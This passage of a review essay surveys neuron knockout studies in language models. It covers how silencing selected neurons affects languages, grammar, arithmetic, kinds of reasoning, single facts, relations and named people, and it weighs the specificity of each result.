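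Script alone can't explain the specialisation, because English and Spanish share an alphabet and still separated almost completely in Armstrong and colleagues' experiment. The results also don't show that neurons specialise only where tokens differ sharply, since the culture knockouts in two of Zhao and colleagues' models were selective even though all the text was in English. Specialisation may therefore be a matter of degree.

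Part of the contrast with academic subjects also comes from how each was measured. Armstrong and colleagues measured NLL on running text for languages and accuracy on multiple-choice questions for subjects. NLL is extremely sensitive to a language knockout because the knockout can affect nearly every token of a passage. Measuring both languages and subjects in both ways would show how much of the contrast remains.

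A stronger test of the cause would be to train a model on English text in which half the documents are written in an invented alphabet. The two halves would share the same grammar and facts. If separate neuron groups still formed, differences between tokens would be enough to produce them.

### Vocabulary or knowledge

Several results suggest a simpler reading of the language knockouts, which is that they remove a model's ability to read or write certain words but leave intact what it learned from texts in that language. Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 language neurons in the second layer of the large LLaMA-2 model and more than 1,000 in each of the last four, but only about 100 in each layer from the 5th to the 47th. The first layers process the incoming tokens and the last ones prepare the choice of the next token, so one would expect to find neurons for vocabulary there.

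The damaged answers are also consistent with selective damage. With its Simplified Chinese neurons silenced, the model still described standing on the summit of Mount Everest, as the question asked, but in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English. This is only one example. In the experiments on script, setting Hindi neurons to their average values on English text made the model write fluent English.

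Le and Li's results for Vietnamese count against the narrowest version of this reading. Their model only had to pick a letter, so an inability to write Vietnamese can't explain why its score fell. The knockout may have damaged its comprehension of the questions, which would still be a loss of vocabulary in a broader sense.

One way to tell whether a knockout stops the model from writing Chinese or makes it worse at predicting Chinese is to split the probability of the right Chinese token into two factors. The first is the probability that the next token is Chinese, and the second is the probability of the right token among the Chinese ones. Suppose these are 0.98 and 0.41 in the intact model, and 0.005 and 0.40 after the knockout. The NLL rises by about 5.3 nats, almost all of it from the first factor. The model has stopped writing Chinese but is still nearly as good at choosing the right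 Chinese token. If the second factor had fallen sharply instead, the model would have lost much of that ability. Armstrong and colleagues report only the total, so their 8.58 nats could come mostly from either factor.

Even a collapse of the second factor could reflect lost vocabulary rather than lost knowledge. To test knowledge, researchers could silence the Chinese neurons and ask in English about facts the model probably learned from Chinese texts, such as details of local history. Correct answers would mean the knowledge had survived the loss of the language. Translation could test reading and writing separately. A model that can still translate from Chinese into English, but not from English into Chinese, has lost only the ability to write Chinese.

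## Knockouts of grammar, arithmetic and kinds of reasoning

Silencing the neurons for an operation, such as adding two numbers or making a verb agree with its subject, can damage that operation and leave most others almost intact. The evidence is fairly strong for grammar and arithmetic, and weaker for reasoning about objects and people. Most of it comes from two large studies from 2026. Han and colleagues defined 46 tasks in advance and chose neurons for them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, by Igor Shilov and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, searched for groups of neurons first and then identified what the groups did.

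### Why minimal pairs isolate an operation

Han and colleagues sorted their tasks into four domains, each of which depends on a different network in the human brain:

- **Language** (8 tasks), such as agreement between subject and verb, or the plurals of invented words
- **Formal reasoning** (20 tasks), covering arithmetic, logic and the output of short computer programs
- **Physical reasoning** (9 tasks), such as whether an object floats, bounces or melts
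- **Social reasoning** (9 tasks), such as what a person feels, wants or believes

Every task consists of minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ slightly but require different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" requires "are", and "The key on the table" requires "is". A neuron that responds to household objects is about equally active on both prompts, so its attribution score is close to zero. A neuron that responds to whether the subject is plural scores highly if the choice of verb depends on that neuron. High scores therefore identify neurons involved in the operation that changes the answer, rather than neurons that respond to the subject matter.

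The method would also discard a chemistry neuron, because both versions of a chemistry question are about chemistry. The results therefore can't show whether academic subjects have their own neurons.

In seven of the nine physical tasks, the pairs are less minimal because the alternative version replaces the whole scene. For example, a flashlight pointed at charcoal, which absorbs the light, becomes one pointed at a steel blade, which reflects it. Neurons that respond to charcoal or steel can then score too, as long as they push the model towards the right answer.

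### Damage within and across domains

The researchers selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per model, in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They then ran the model on a different task and gave these neurons the values they would have had on the alternative version of the question. They never tested a task on its own neurons, which left 2,070 combinations of tasks. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points:

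| Domain | Own neurons, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons, tasks in this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The damage is specific both within rows and within columns of the damage matrix, although the difference for social reasoning could be due to chance (p = 0.074 and 0.146). All six models showed the overall pattern, with target damage 6.1 to 12.3 times as large as off-target damage.

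The overall averages of 25.9 and 2.5 points mostly reflect formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 combinations within a domain. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the averages to 19.1 and 2.4, which is still a ratio of about eight. Some tasks are also closely related. For example, the nine arithmetic tasks include adding two numbers and adding three, each in digits and in words, so it is unsurprising that they need the same neurons.

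Arithmetic shares substantially more neurons with code than with physical reasoning. This fits the finding that silencing code neurons harmed performance on school mathematics. That damage was off-target in Armstrong and colleagues' experiment but would count as damage within one domain in Han and colleagues' scheme, so how specific a knockout looks depends partly on how researchers divide the domains.

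The seven physical tasks described above all show the model two solved examples and ask it to label a third case. A neuron that helps match a new case to a label would therefore help with all seven, even if it contributed no knowledge of physics. Three of the social tasks use the same format, which might also explain why the physical neurons did the most damage outside their own domain. Comparing the damage to those three with the damage to the other six social tasks would test this.

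Specificity also depended on the size of the group. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing 0.05% of neurons lowered scores by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points outside it. Replacing 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The ratio between the two drops fell from 13 to 2.6, although the difference between them grew from 14 to 26 points. Group size may therefore explain some of the contrast with the results of Armstrong and colleagues, whose subject groups were much larger.

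### Silencing neurons or misleading the model

These results come from counterfactual replacement, which does more than remove information. If the model reads "The keys" and its number neurons take the values they would have for "The key", they actively point to the wrong verb. The comparison with zeros that Han and colleagues ran in Qwen2.5-32B, mentioned earlier, shows how much this matters. The losses are again in percentage points:

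| Domain | Counterfactual, same domain | Counterfactual, other domains | Zero, same domain | Zero, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Setting the neurons to zero does much less damage, though the damage is still specific. Most of the 32.9 points for formal reasoning evidently came from giving the model the wrong information, and the model works fairly well without the neurons. The damage may be small because other neurons carry the same information or compensate for the loss, as in the experiments on self-repair, or because the groups are too small.

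Setting neurons to zero can also reveal off-target damage that counterfactual replacement hides. For example, a neuron chosen for arithmetic might also help the model read any question. It would be equally active on both versions of a physical task, so swapping in its alternative value would change nothing, but setting it to zero would hurt performance. The losses in other domains stayed below one point, so the chosen neurons do not seem to include many that serve every task.

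Han and colleagues give one example of the damage in free text. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a hot car would affect a rubber band left inside, this time setting 5% of neurons to zero. The model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes when its language neurons were disabled, and wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when its physical reasoning neurons were disabled. This is a double dissociation, but one example isn't enough to tell how often it occurs.

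### Whether similar wording explains the domains

Besides the comparison with GPT-2, the researchers checked whether similar wording explains the shared neurons by grouping the 46 tasks in several ways and comparing each grouping with the four domains. They scored the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance:

| Basis for grouping the tasks | Match with the four domains |
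|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence meanings, from a separate language model | 0.39 |
| Word meanings | 0.36 |
| Vocabulary in common | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own representations of the input tokens | 0.04 |

Similar wording alone therefore doesn't reproduce the domains. In a regression, tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their questions would predict, under all four measures of similarity. But the extra overlap was much smaller when the regression controlled for sentence meaning (a coefficient of 0.14) than with the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47), so some of what looks like a shared kind of reasoning may be shared meaning. The researchers ran these checks only on the overlap between neuron groups, not on the knockout damage.

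The comparison with GPT-2, in which only language separated from the other domains, is also a check on neuron overlap. GPT-2 answered both versions of a question correctly 77% of the time on language tasks but only 3% to 9% of the time on the others. Those scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing because the model mostly gave the same answer to both versions. With the language tasks left out, tasks in the same domain shared only 1.6 times as many neurons as tasks in different domains, and this difference was barely significant.

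Han and colleagues conclude that the finer division appears only in models that can solve the tasks. That is plausible, but the version of GPT-2 they used has only 36,864 neurons, so a group of 0.1% contains about 37, and overlaps between such small groups are noisy. A larger model that fails the same tasks, such as an early training checkpoint of a modern model, would make a better comparison.

### Contrasts in activation without attribution

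An earlier attempt to find such divisions, *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), had mixed results. It used a localizer, a method from brain research that compares activity in two conditions that differ in one respect. To find language units, the researchers gave ten models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, then selected the units whose activity differed most between the two. These units are coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, not feed-forward neurons.

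Setting 0.125% of these units to zero clearly lowered scores on three language tests in all ten models, while silencing random units had little effect. With 1% silenced, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were silenced instead.

To select units for reasoning, the researchers contrasted hard with easy arithmetic. If these units are used for demanding thought, silencing them should hurt performance most on difficult mathematics problems. Three of ten models showed this pattern. To select units for social reasoning, the researchers contrasted stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph. Silencing these units had the expected effect in four of ten models.

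In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the reasoning experiments with more models and tests. Silencing the selected 1% of units did not do significantly more damage than silencing random units on any of the six tests. On one mathematics test, silencing the least active units did the most damage. On all three tests of social reasoning, silencing the units selected for arithmetic lowered scores more than silencing those selected for social reasoning.

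Han and colleagues' result may still be right, because the methods differ in at least three ways. A localizer selects units that respond differently to two conditions, whether or not the model's answer depends on them. The two conditions also don't have to match nearly as closely. For example, hard arithmetic differs from easy arithmetic in the length of the numbers as well as the effort required. Finally, silencing a coordinate of the residual stream disturbs the contributions of many neurons at once, which probably makes the damage less specific, as with the whole blocks in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* No experiment has changed these three things one at a time.

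AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without its language units can't perform any task given in words, but in Han and colleagues' experiments, disabling language neurons lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point. The way each group chose its units may also explain this difference. AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted sentences with invented words, which picks out whatever the model needs to make sense of text, and every task depends on that. Han and colleagues used minimal pairs about grammatical agreement, which pick out something much narrower, and a model can confuse "is" with "are" and still do arithmetic.

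### Grammar is not one group

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, by Daria Kryvosheieva and colleagues, shows how narrow the groups of units for grammar can be. The researchers tested seven models on 67 points of English grammar, using pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each point, they used half of the pairs to select the 1% of residual-stream units whose activity differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the other half to test the model.

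Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. When the researchers used average values instead of zeros, the gap between selected and random units was only about two points.

They then measured how many units different points of grammar share. For three types of agreement, the overlaps were substantial:

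| Type of agreement | Example | Overlap within the type |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | "this hat", "these hats" | 69% |
| Subject and verb | "the actress stands" | 40% |
| Pronoun and antecedent | "Katherine … herself" | 23% |

Units for one type of agreement also overlapped by 15% to 23% with units for another type, but by only 6% to 8% with units for other points of grammar. The points within some traditional categories, such as quantifiers, shared hardly any units. No unit was selected for all 67 points. On this evidence, the models have units for agreement but none for grammar as a whole.

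Five of the eight tasks in Han and colleagues' language domain test agreement, so the 20.4-point loss may mainly be evidence that different types of agreement share neurons. A language domain made up of quantifiers, word order and ellipsis might look much less unified.

Some agreement units are also shared between languages. In Gemma, the units for agreement in Russian and English overlapped by 10%, and those for Chinese and English by 2.2%, compared with 1% expected by chance. Across 57 languages, the units for subject-verb agreement overlapped more between languages with similar syntax. But these overlaps all come from the selection step, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues write that further interventions are necessary to show how much the shared units matter.

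*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler, 2025) looked for neurons that help determine the next word's part of speech. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B unfinished sentences whose next word should clearly be a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. Using integrated gradients and a statistical test, they selected 5,228 feed-forward neurons, or 1.1% of the total. Disabling all of them changed the part of speech of the model's next word 41.2% of the time on average, compared with 3.6% for random neurons.

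The effect was largest for adjectives (59.2%) and smallest for nouns (22.3%). But the researchers silenced the neurons for all four parts of speech together, so the result can't show that any of them serve only verbs or only nouns. It also doesn't show that the damage was limited to grammar, because a model that could no longer use the context of the sentence would also produce words of the wrong part of speech. If that model tended to default to nouns, the effect would be smallest for nouns.

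### Six neurons for the word after "an"

Shilov and colleagues took the opposite approach and did not choose any tasks. They grouped neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly contributed to the same predictions, using the procedure described earlier, and put each group through three tests on new prompts. They measured the effect on the next-token probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

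KL = Σ *p* ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is a token's probability in the intact model and *q* its probability after the intervention. A value of 0 means that nothing has changed. If the intact model were certain of one token, halving that token's probability would give a KL of 0.69. The tests are:

1. **The group is necessary.** Silencing it gives a KL of at least 0.7.
2. **The group is sufficient.** Silencing all other feed-forward neurons in the same layers gives a KL of at most 0.2.
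3. **The layers matter.** Silencing the group and all those other neurons gives a KL of at least 0.7.

Without the third test, any group of neurons in a layer that contributes nothing to the prediction would pass the second. The researchers leave a few "always on" neurons active in both tests because these neurons contribute to more than a fifth of all predictions.

One of the groups has six neurons, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's first choice is "essential". With the six neurons silenced, it is "crucial". The researchers tried the group on 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", which they had sampled without checking whether the group was active:

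| Silenced in the six layers | Median KL |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| Everything except the six and four "always on" neurons | 0.053 |
| Everything except the four "always on" neurons | 3.15 |

Silencing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. So ten of the 86,016 neurons in these layers are enough to preserve the prediction on most prompts. The other 26 layers and all attention blocks stayed intact, so the six neurons do not produce the next word by themselves. Removing only the six did more damage than removing them along with almost all the other neurons in their layers. Without the six, the remaining neurons apparently push the model towards the wrong words.

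Some evidence also suggests that the group does little else. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed all three tests, 99.7% ended in "an". But this figure leaves out prompts where the group was necessary but not sufficient, including any where the six neurons helped a larger group make other predictions. Silencing the six neurons throughout ordinary text and measuring the loss on all words except "an" would show the off-target damage.

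### Redundant voting

The researchers also tested all 64 possible subsets of the six neurons, on 100 prompts where the full group had passed. They kept the other neurons in the six layers silent, apart from the "always on" ones. These are some of the results:

| Members of the group still active | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
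| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

No single neuron in the group is necessary, not even the one in layer 14, which produces most of the effect when it is the only one left. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. The neurons contribute unequally to the same outcome, and several different combinations of them are enough to produce it.

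In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, however, silencing a single neuron raised the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37. It is therefore risky to infer a group's importance from the effects of its individual neurons, or the reverse.

### Arithmetic across subjects

The search also found groups for arithmetic. Silencing eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 changed the model's continuation of "43 active cases (40 at the border and" from "three" to "four". A group of 42 neurons helps with multiplication and division in several settings, including completing the factorisation of 799 as 17 × 47 and converting units.

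Such groups can help answer questions about very different subjects. Feucht and colleagues had earlier found 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model that it uses both to add numbers and to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. Shilov and colleagues used these neurons to check their scoring method. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in the layer included 17 of the 28 for plain addition and 14 of the 15 that mattered for weekdays. Knocking out these neurons should therefore harm some calendar and arithmetic questions but spare those that don't require addition. A damage matrix with one column per subject would obscure this pattern.

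### Operations and topics

The groups explain only a small part of what the model does. In 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed all three tests in at least one layer, compared with about 3% for groups of shuffled neurons. The share falls to 8.7% for at least four layers and to 3.3% for at least twelve. The remaining prompts may depend on larger sets of neurons or on small groups that the search missed.

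Among the groups that the AI model labelled, those for grammar and for topics make a striking contrast:

| Kind of group | Share of labelled groups | Share of prompts these groups explain |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |

A typical grammar group is therefore involved in about 16 times as many predictions as a typical topic group. The search setting used for these labels explained 5.7% of all prompts, so topic groups account for fewer than 2 in 1,000.

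The topic groups promote the vocabulary of a field without favouring any one word. According to the instructions for labelling them, the model's predictions still suit the field when the group is silenced. By this definition, silencing a football group changes which football words the model is most likely to predict, but its predictions still suit a text about football.

Shilov and colleagues speculate that a model benefits from reserving neurons for frequent computations that need a precise answer, because this protects those computations from interference. Han and colleagues also attribute their domains to the need to avoid interference, both when a model uses several kinds of reasoning at once and when it learns. The idea fits the toy models of superposition, in which features that were always present each got their own dimension and rare ones overlapped. Similarly, agreement matters in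 almost every English sentence, whereas abstract algebra seldom comes up. The idea also fits the order of Han and colleagues' ratios, which are 44 for language and 11 for formal reasoning but only about 4 for physical and social reasoning, where the answers depend more on general knowledge.

However, both methods favour operations over topics. Minimal pairs cancel a topic out, as explained above. The KL threshold works against topics in a different way. Suppose a group doubles the total probability of football words in a match report from 0.2 to 0.4, leaving the proportions among football words and among other words unchanged. Silencing it gives

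KL = 0.4 ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2) + 0.6 ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8) = 0.10

The group would fail the test by a wide margin, even though disabling it makes football words half as likely. A group that decides between "is" and "are" can easily pass, because the whole prediction depends on that choice. The search is also biased towards frequent behaviours.

The evidence still favours the view that precise, frequent operations are easier to localise than subject matter, since Armstrong and colleagues used neither minimal pairs nor a KL threshold and found weak separation between academic subjects. But it doesn't show whether frequency or precision is responsible. Continuing a series of Roman numerals is rare but precise, while keeping to a formal tone is common but imprecise. Disabling the neurons for each, selected by the same method and in equal numbers, would help separate the two explanations.

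## Knockouts of single facts and relations

Silencing a few neurons can weaken a single fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, or a type of fact, with little effect on unrelated facts. Knockouts might work better on facts than on subjects or languages because facts are narrower. But the damage often spreads to closely related facts, and a model that gives a wrong answer may still store the fact.

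### Four neurons per fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, introduced the term "knowledge neuron". They studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words and has 36,864 feed-forward neurons. They had BERT complete about nine differently worded sentences for each fact, and chose neurons in three steps:

1. They used integrated gradients to score how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the right answer.
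2. For each sentence, they kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score.
3. They then kept only the neurons that passed step 2 for most of the sentences, to filter out those that respond to a particular wording.

This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. The cutoff in step 3 was adjusted until this average lay between two and five, so the small number is not a finding. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of Ireland and France, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09.

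Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons chosen by activation. A 29% drop does not necessarily change the model's answer.

These figures cover only the target fact. To measure off-target damage, Dai and colleagues tried to erase whole relations. They took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among a relation's facts and set their output weights to zero, which has the same effect as silencing them. The table converts their perplexities into rises in NLL, in nats:

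| Erased relation | Target relation | Other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Citizenship | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Occupation | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Place of work | 0.88 | 0.10 |

The averages are 0.69 and 0.05, a ratio of about 14, so the erasure was far more specific than the knockouts of academic subjects. However, BERT seems to have predicted two of these relations poorly even before the erasure, when its perplexity was 1,450 on places of birth and 2,279 on occupations. If these figures refer to the missing word alone, BERT typically gave the right answer a probability below 0.1%. The experiment also had no random control.

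### The same search finds neurons for grammar

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar, using pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses". In BERT, the search found the same neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. Silencing it also made plural words like "two" and "several" less probable, although the search had not included them. By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammar was about as localised as facts.

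This alone doesn't count against knowledge neurons, since a model could have neurons for both. But it shows that the search finds neurons that favour a word, whether or not the word states a fact. The effects also followed word choice more closely than grammar. For example, silencing the plural neuron made "scattered" less probable, a word that usually comes before plural nouns, although grammar also allows "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons hold patterns of which words go together, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge.

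The knockouts rarely changed BERT's choice between the two words. The largest drop in accuracy was from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

Silencing grammar neurons had a weaker effect in LLaMA-2-7B. Niu and colleagues attribute this to each neuron mattering less in a larger model, which is plausible because four neurons make up one in 9,000 of the neurons in BERT but one in 88,000 of those in LLaMA-2-7B. But size can't fully explain how localised a pattern is. The researchers also measured how consistently the same neurons scored highly across prompts, where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones. On four agreement tasks, consistency was 0.56 to 0.67 in BERT and 0.24 to 0.48 in LLaMA-2-7B,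 but only 0.15 to 0.24 in GPT-2, which has as many neurons as BERT.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) found an even less specific result in the last layer of GPT-2. Balogh scored neurons on 20 factual prompts using Dai and colleagues' method. Eight neurons ranked among the top 20 on at least 16 of the prompts, though the facts had little in common. Silencing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. Four of the eight neurons also appear in Niu and colleagues' lists of grammar neurons for GPT-2, if both papers number neurons the same way. Three are listed for masculine pronouns such as "himself" and one for singular verbs.

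Comparing different wordings of the same fact can't filter out neurons that help with every question, because these neurons are selected for every wording. Such neurons were evidently rare in BERT, where facts with different relations shared almost no neurons. But in the subject experiment by Chen, Dejl and Toni, integrated gradients alone also selected unspecific neurons in Llama-2-7B, so the low overlap in BERT may not carry over to other models.

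### Neurons for a relation

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, by Yihong Liu and colleagues, looks for neurons that serve a relation whatever the fact's subject. The researchers studied 12 relations in two sizes of Llama-2, including a company's chief executive, a person's mother and a star's constellation. They used Kojima and colleagues' method to rank neurons by how selectively they responded to a relation, then silenced the top 3,000 and tested the model on 50 new questions with different subjects. They count each output of the three weight matrices in a feed-forward block as a neuron, so the 3,000 are about 0.4% of the 7B model's 835,584 neurons.

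Silencing the selected neurons clearly lowered accuracy for most relations, while silencing 3,000 random neurons hardly changed it. The selection and test questions had no subjects in common, so the loss can't be due to neurons for particular people or companies. It could still be due to neurons for a type of answer, such as country names.

Silencing more neurons did more damage, but the rate varied widely between relations. Silencing only 50 neurons lowered accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, whereas the 7B model still got about 20% of occupations right after 50,000 were silenced. Average accuracy on the other relations stayed stable until the researchers silenced 3,000 to 10,000 neurons. Silencing 50,000 neurons for company headquarters reduced accuracy on all 12 relations almost to zero.

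Liu and colleagues also identified 103 questions that the 7B model answered correctly with 1,000 neurons silenced but not with 3,000. When they silenced only the additional 2,000, the model failed on 25 of these questions. It answered the other 78 correctly with either set silenced alone, so it must have had more than one way of producing those answers.

Some relations share many neurons. In the 7B model, the groups for mothers and fathers shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, perhaps because the questions used to select them were mostly about the same celebrities. The groups for a person's occupation and an athlete's playing position shared 297, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Silencing the neurons for which sport a person plays also harmed answers about playing positions, but the reverse was not true. This makes sense if the model has to identify the sport before it can name the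 position. Silencing the constellation neurons harmed answers about which continent a landmark is on, though the connection there is less obvious.

Silencing one relation's neurons sometimes improved accuracy on another relation. In the 7B model, accuracy at naming people's mothers rose when the researchers silenced the neurons for any of five other relations. Silencing the neurons for chief executives slightly improved answers about company headquarters in both models. Liu and colleagues suggest that some neurons interfere with the model's answers about other relations. But one answer out of 50 changes accuracy by two percentage points, so the small gains may be due to chance. The effects also differed between models, as silencing the neurons for a landmark's country helped the 7B model name the landmark's continent but made the 13B model worse at it.

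### Locating "CEO" in the weights

Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, selected neurons without running the model on any text. A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers as long as a neuron's list of input weights. They compared the embedding of "CEO" with every neuron's input weights and set the most similar weights to zero, so those neurons no longer received any input from the text.

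They tested eight models on the chief executives of 500 companies, with national capitals as the off-target task. The table shows four of the models with 2% of their neurons disabled. The figures seem to be percentages of the intact model's score:

| Model | CEOs, selected neurons | CEOs, random neurons | Capitals, selected neurons | Capitals, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 355M | 41 | 83 | 88 | 93 |
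| OPT-6.7B | 7 | 87 | 100 | 98 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 14 | 76 | 71 | 96 |
| Bloom-176B | 15 | 87 | 99 | 100 |

The damage looks extremely specific in OPT and Bloom partly because capitals were an easy comparison. In the five smaller models, the researchers also tested stock ticker symbols, film directors and authors. Disabling the CEO neurons lowered scores by 80% to 90% on CEOs in most of these models, by at most about 10% on capitals, and by about 50% on ticker symbols. The average loss over the four off-target tasks was 30% to 40%. The loss on CEOs was therefore at least 8 times the loss on capitals, but only 2 to 3 times the average off-target loss.

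Neurons with input weights similar to the embedding of "CEO" may also help the model recognise that word. Disabling them might stop the model from understanding the question even if it still links Apple to its chief executive's name. Asking "Who runs Apple?", or which company a given person runs, would help show whether the model has lost the word or the fact.

### Several groups for the same fact

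Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, searched GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B for degenerate knowledge neurons, the interchangeable groups mentioned earlier. "Degenerate" is a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job but also have other jobs. In the paper's illustration, two groups both store the fact that Delta is the dominant COVID-19 variant, but one also stores the capital of China and the other the capital of the United States.

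The researchers started from a fact's knowledge neurons and grouped the strongly connected ones into clusters. They kept the clusters that could each produce the answer on its own, then silenced them one after another. The probability of the right answer fell by less than 20% while at least one cluster remained active, and by about 40% to 60% once all of them were silenced.

This pattern arises partly because the researchers kept only clusters that were sufficient on their own. The drop after silencing every cluster is more informative. About half of the original probability remained, so other parts of the model must also have contributed to the answer. These results cover only the target fact. If each cluster serves other facts, as the definition requires, silencing all of them should harm those facts too.

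### One neuron for one person

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons tied to a person or place instead of a relation. They gave Qwen2.5-7B varied phrases about 200 well-known names, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each name, they selected the neuron with the strongest and steadiest activation at the end of the name. This neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the names.

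The researchers then multiplied each neuron's activation by a negative number. With a factor of −3 for the Obama neuron, a score for how well the model recalled facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump fell only to 0.996. They found a similar name-specific loss for 131 of the 200 neurons. However, a factor of −3 reverses the neuron's signal and makes it three times as strong. Like counterfactual replacement, this may push the model toward wrong answers, so setting the neuron to zero might do less damage.

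A second experiment gives stronger evidence that these neurons carry a person's identity. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave the model an average representation of a name at that position, and activated one person's neuron there. On 109 questions that the model could handle with the real name, a right answer was then among its top five next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another person's neuron. Misspellings, acronyms and translations of a name mostly led to the same neuron, so it does not merely detect one string of letters.

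These are some of the most specific effects of single neurons in any language model. But the evidence was weaker in the other six models that Yona and colleagues tested, and it comes from tests on famous names.

### A changed answer and a removed fact

Defenders of knowledge neurons can point out that the neurons don't have to be perfectly selective to be useful. Chen, Cao and colleagues accept that the theory has limits but argue that it often leads to meaningful results. For example, they taught LLaMA2-7B new facts by retraining only its degenerate knowledge neurons. The model then got 68% of the new facts and 63% of the old ones right. Retraining the whole model gave 69% on the new facts but only 36% on the old ones. Retraining the same number of random neurons did worse than retraining the chosen ones, with 48% on both.

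Critics can reply that changing an answer doesn't remove the fact behind it. Niu and colleagues show this with ROME, the method for rewriting facts mentioned earlier. After they changed "dentist" to "lawyer" in GPT-2 XL, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". ROME changes weights rather than silencing neurons, but knockouts can have the same problem. When Liu and colleagues silenced the 13B model's neurons for a landmark's country, the model could no longer answer such questions in English but still could in German, so the facts were still in the model.

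*Knowledge Localization* (2024), an earlier paper that shares five authors with *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, questions whether facts have fixed neurons. It reports that facts without fixed neurons are common, and proposes that neurons correspond to particular queries instead. If so, silencing the neurons for one question about Dublin may leave the model able to answer another.

The critics are right that showing a fact is gone requires testing paraphrases, other languages, the reversed question, and questions that require a further step of reasoning from the fact. But their objection does not refute the weaker claim that a model relies on certain neurons more for one fact than for others. "Knowledge neuron" is a reasonable name for such a neuron, as long as it does not imply that the neuron stores the fact.

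### Whether narrower content is easier to isolate

Targeting narrower content makes the damage more specific, especially when the comparison is with distant content. Erasing a relation in BERT took only 20 neurons and did little damage to other relations on average. In OPT and Bloom, disabling neurons for facts about CEOs spared facts about capitals. No knockout of an academic subject described above was as specific.

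A single fact is easy to separate from chemistry or music, but much harder to separate from similar facts. Chief executives and ticker symbols both involve knowledge about companies, and facts with the same relation shared about 30% of their knowledge neurons in BERT. Equally narrow targets can also differ in how easy they are to remove. Constellations and occupations are both single relations, but silencing 50 neurons was enough to heavily damage one, while the other partly survived the loss of 50,000.

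The studies used different models and selection methods, so comparing them can't show how much narrowing the target helps by itself. A direct test would use one model and one method to select neurons for the capital of Ireland, for all capitals and for geography as a whole. It would then measure how much disabling each group damages the most similar content and unrelated content.

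## Whether directions, learned features or special training allow cleaner removal

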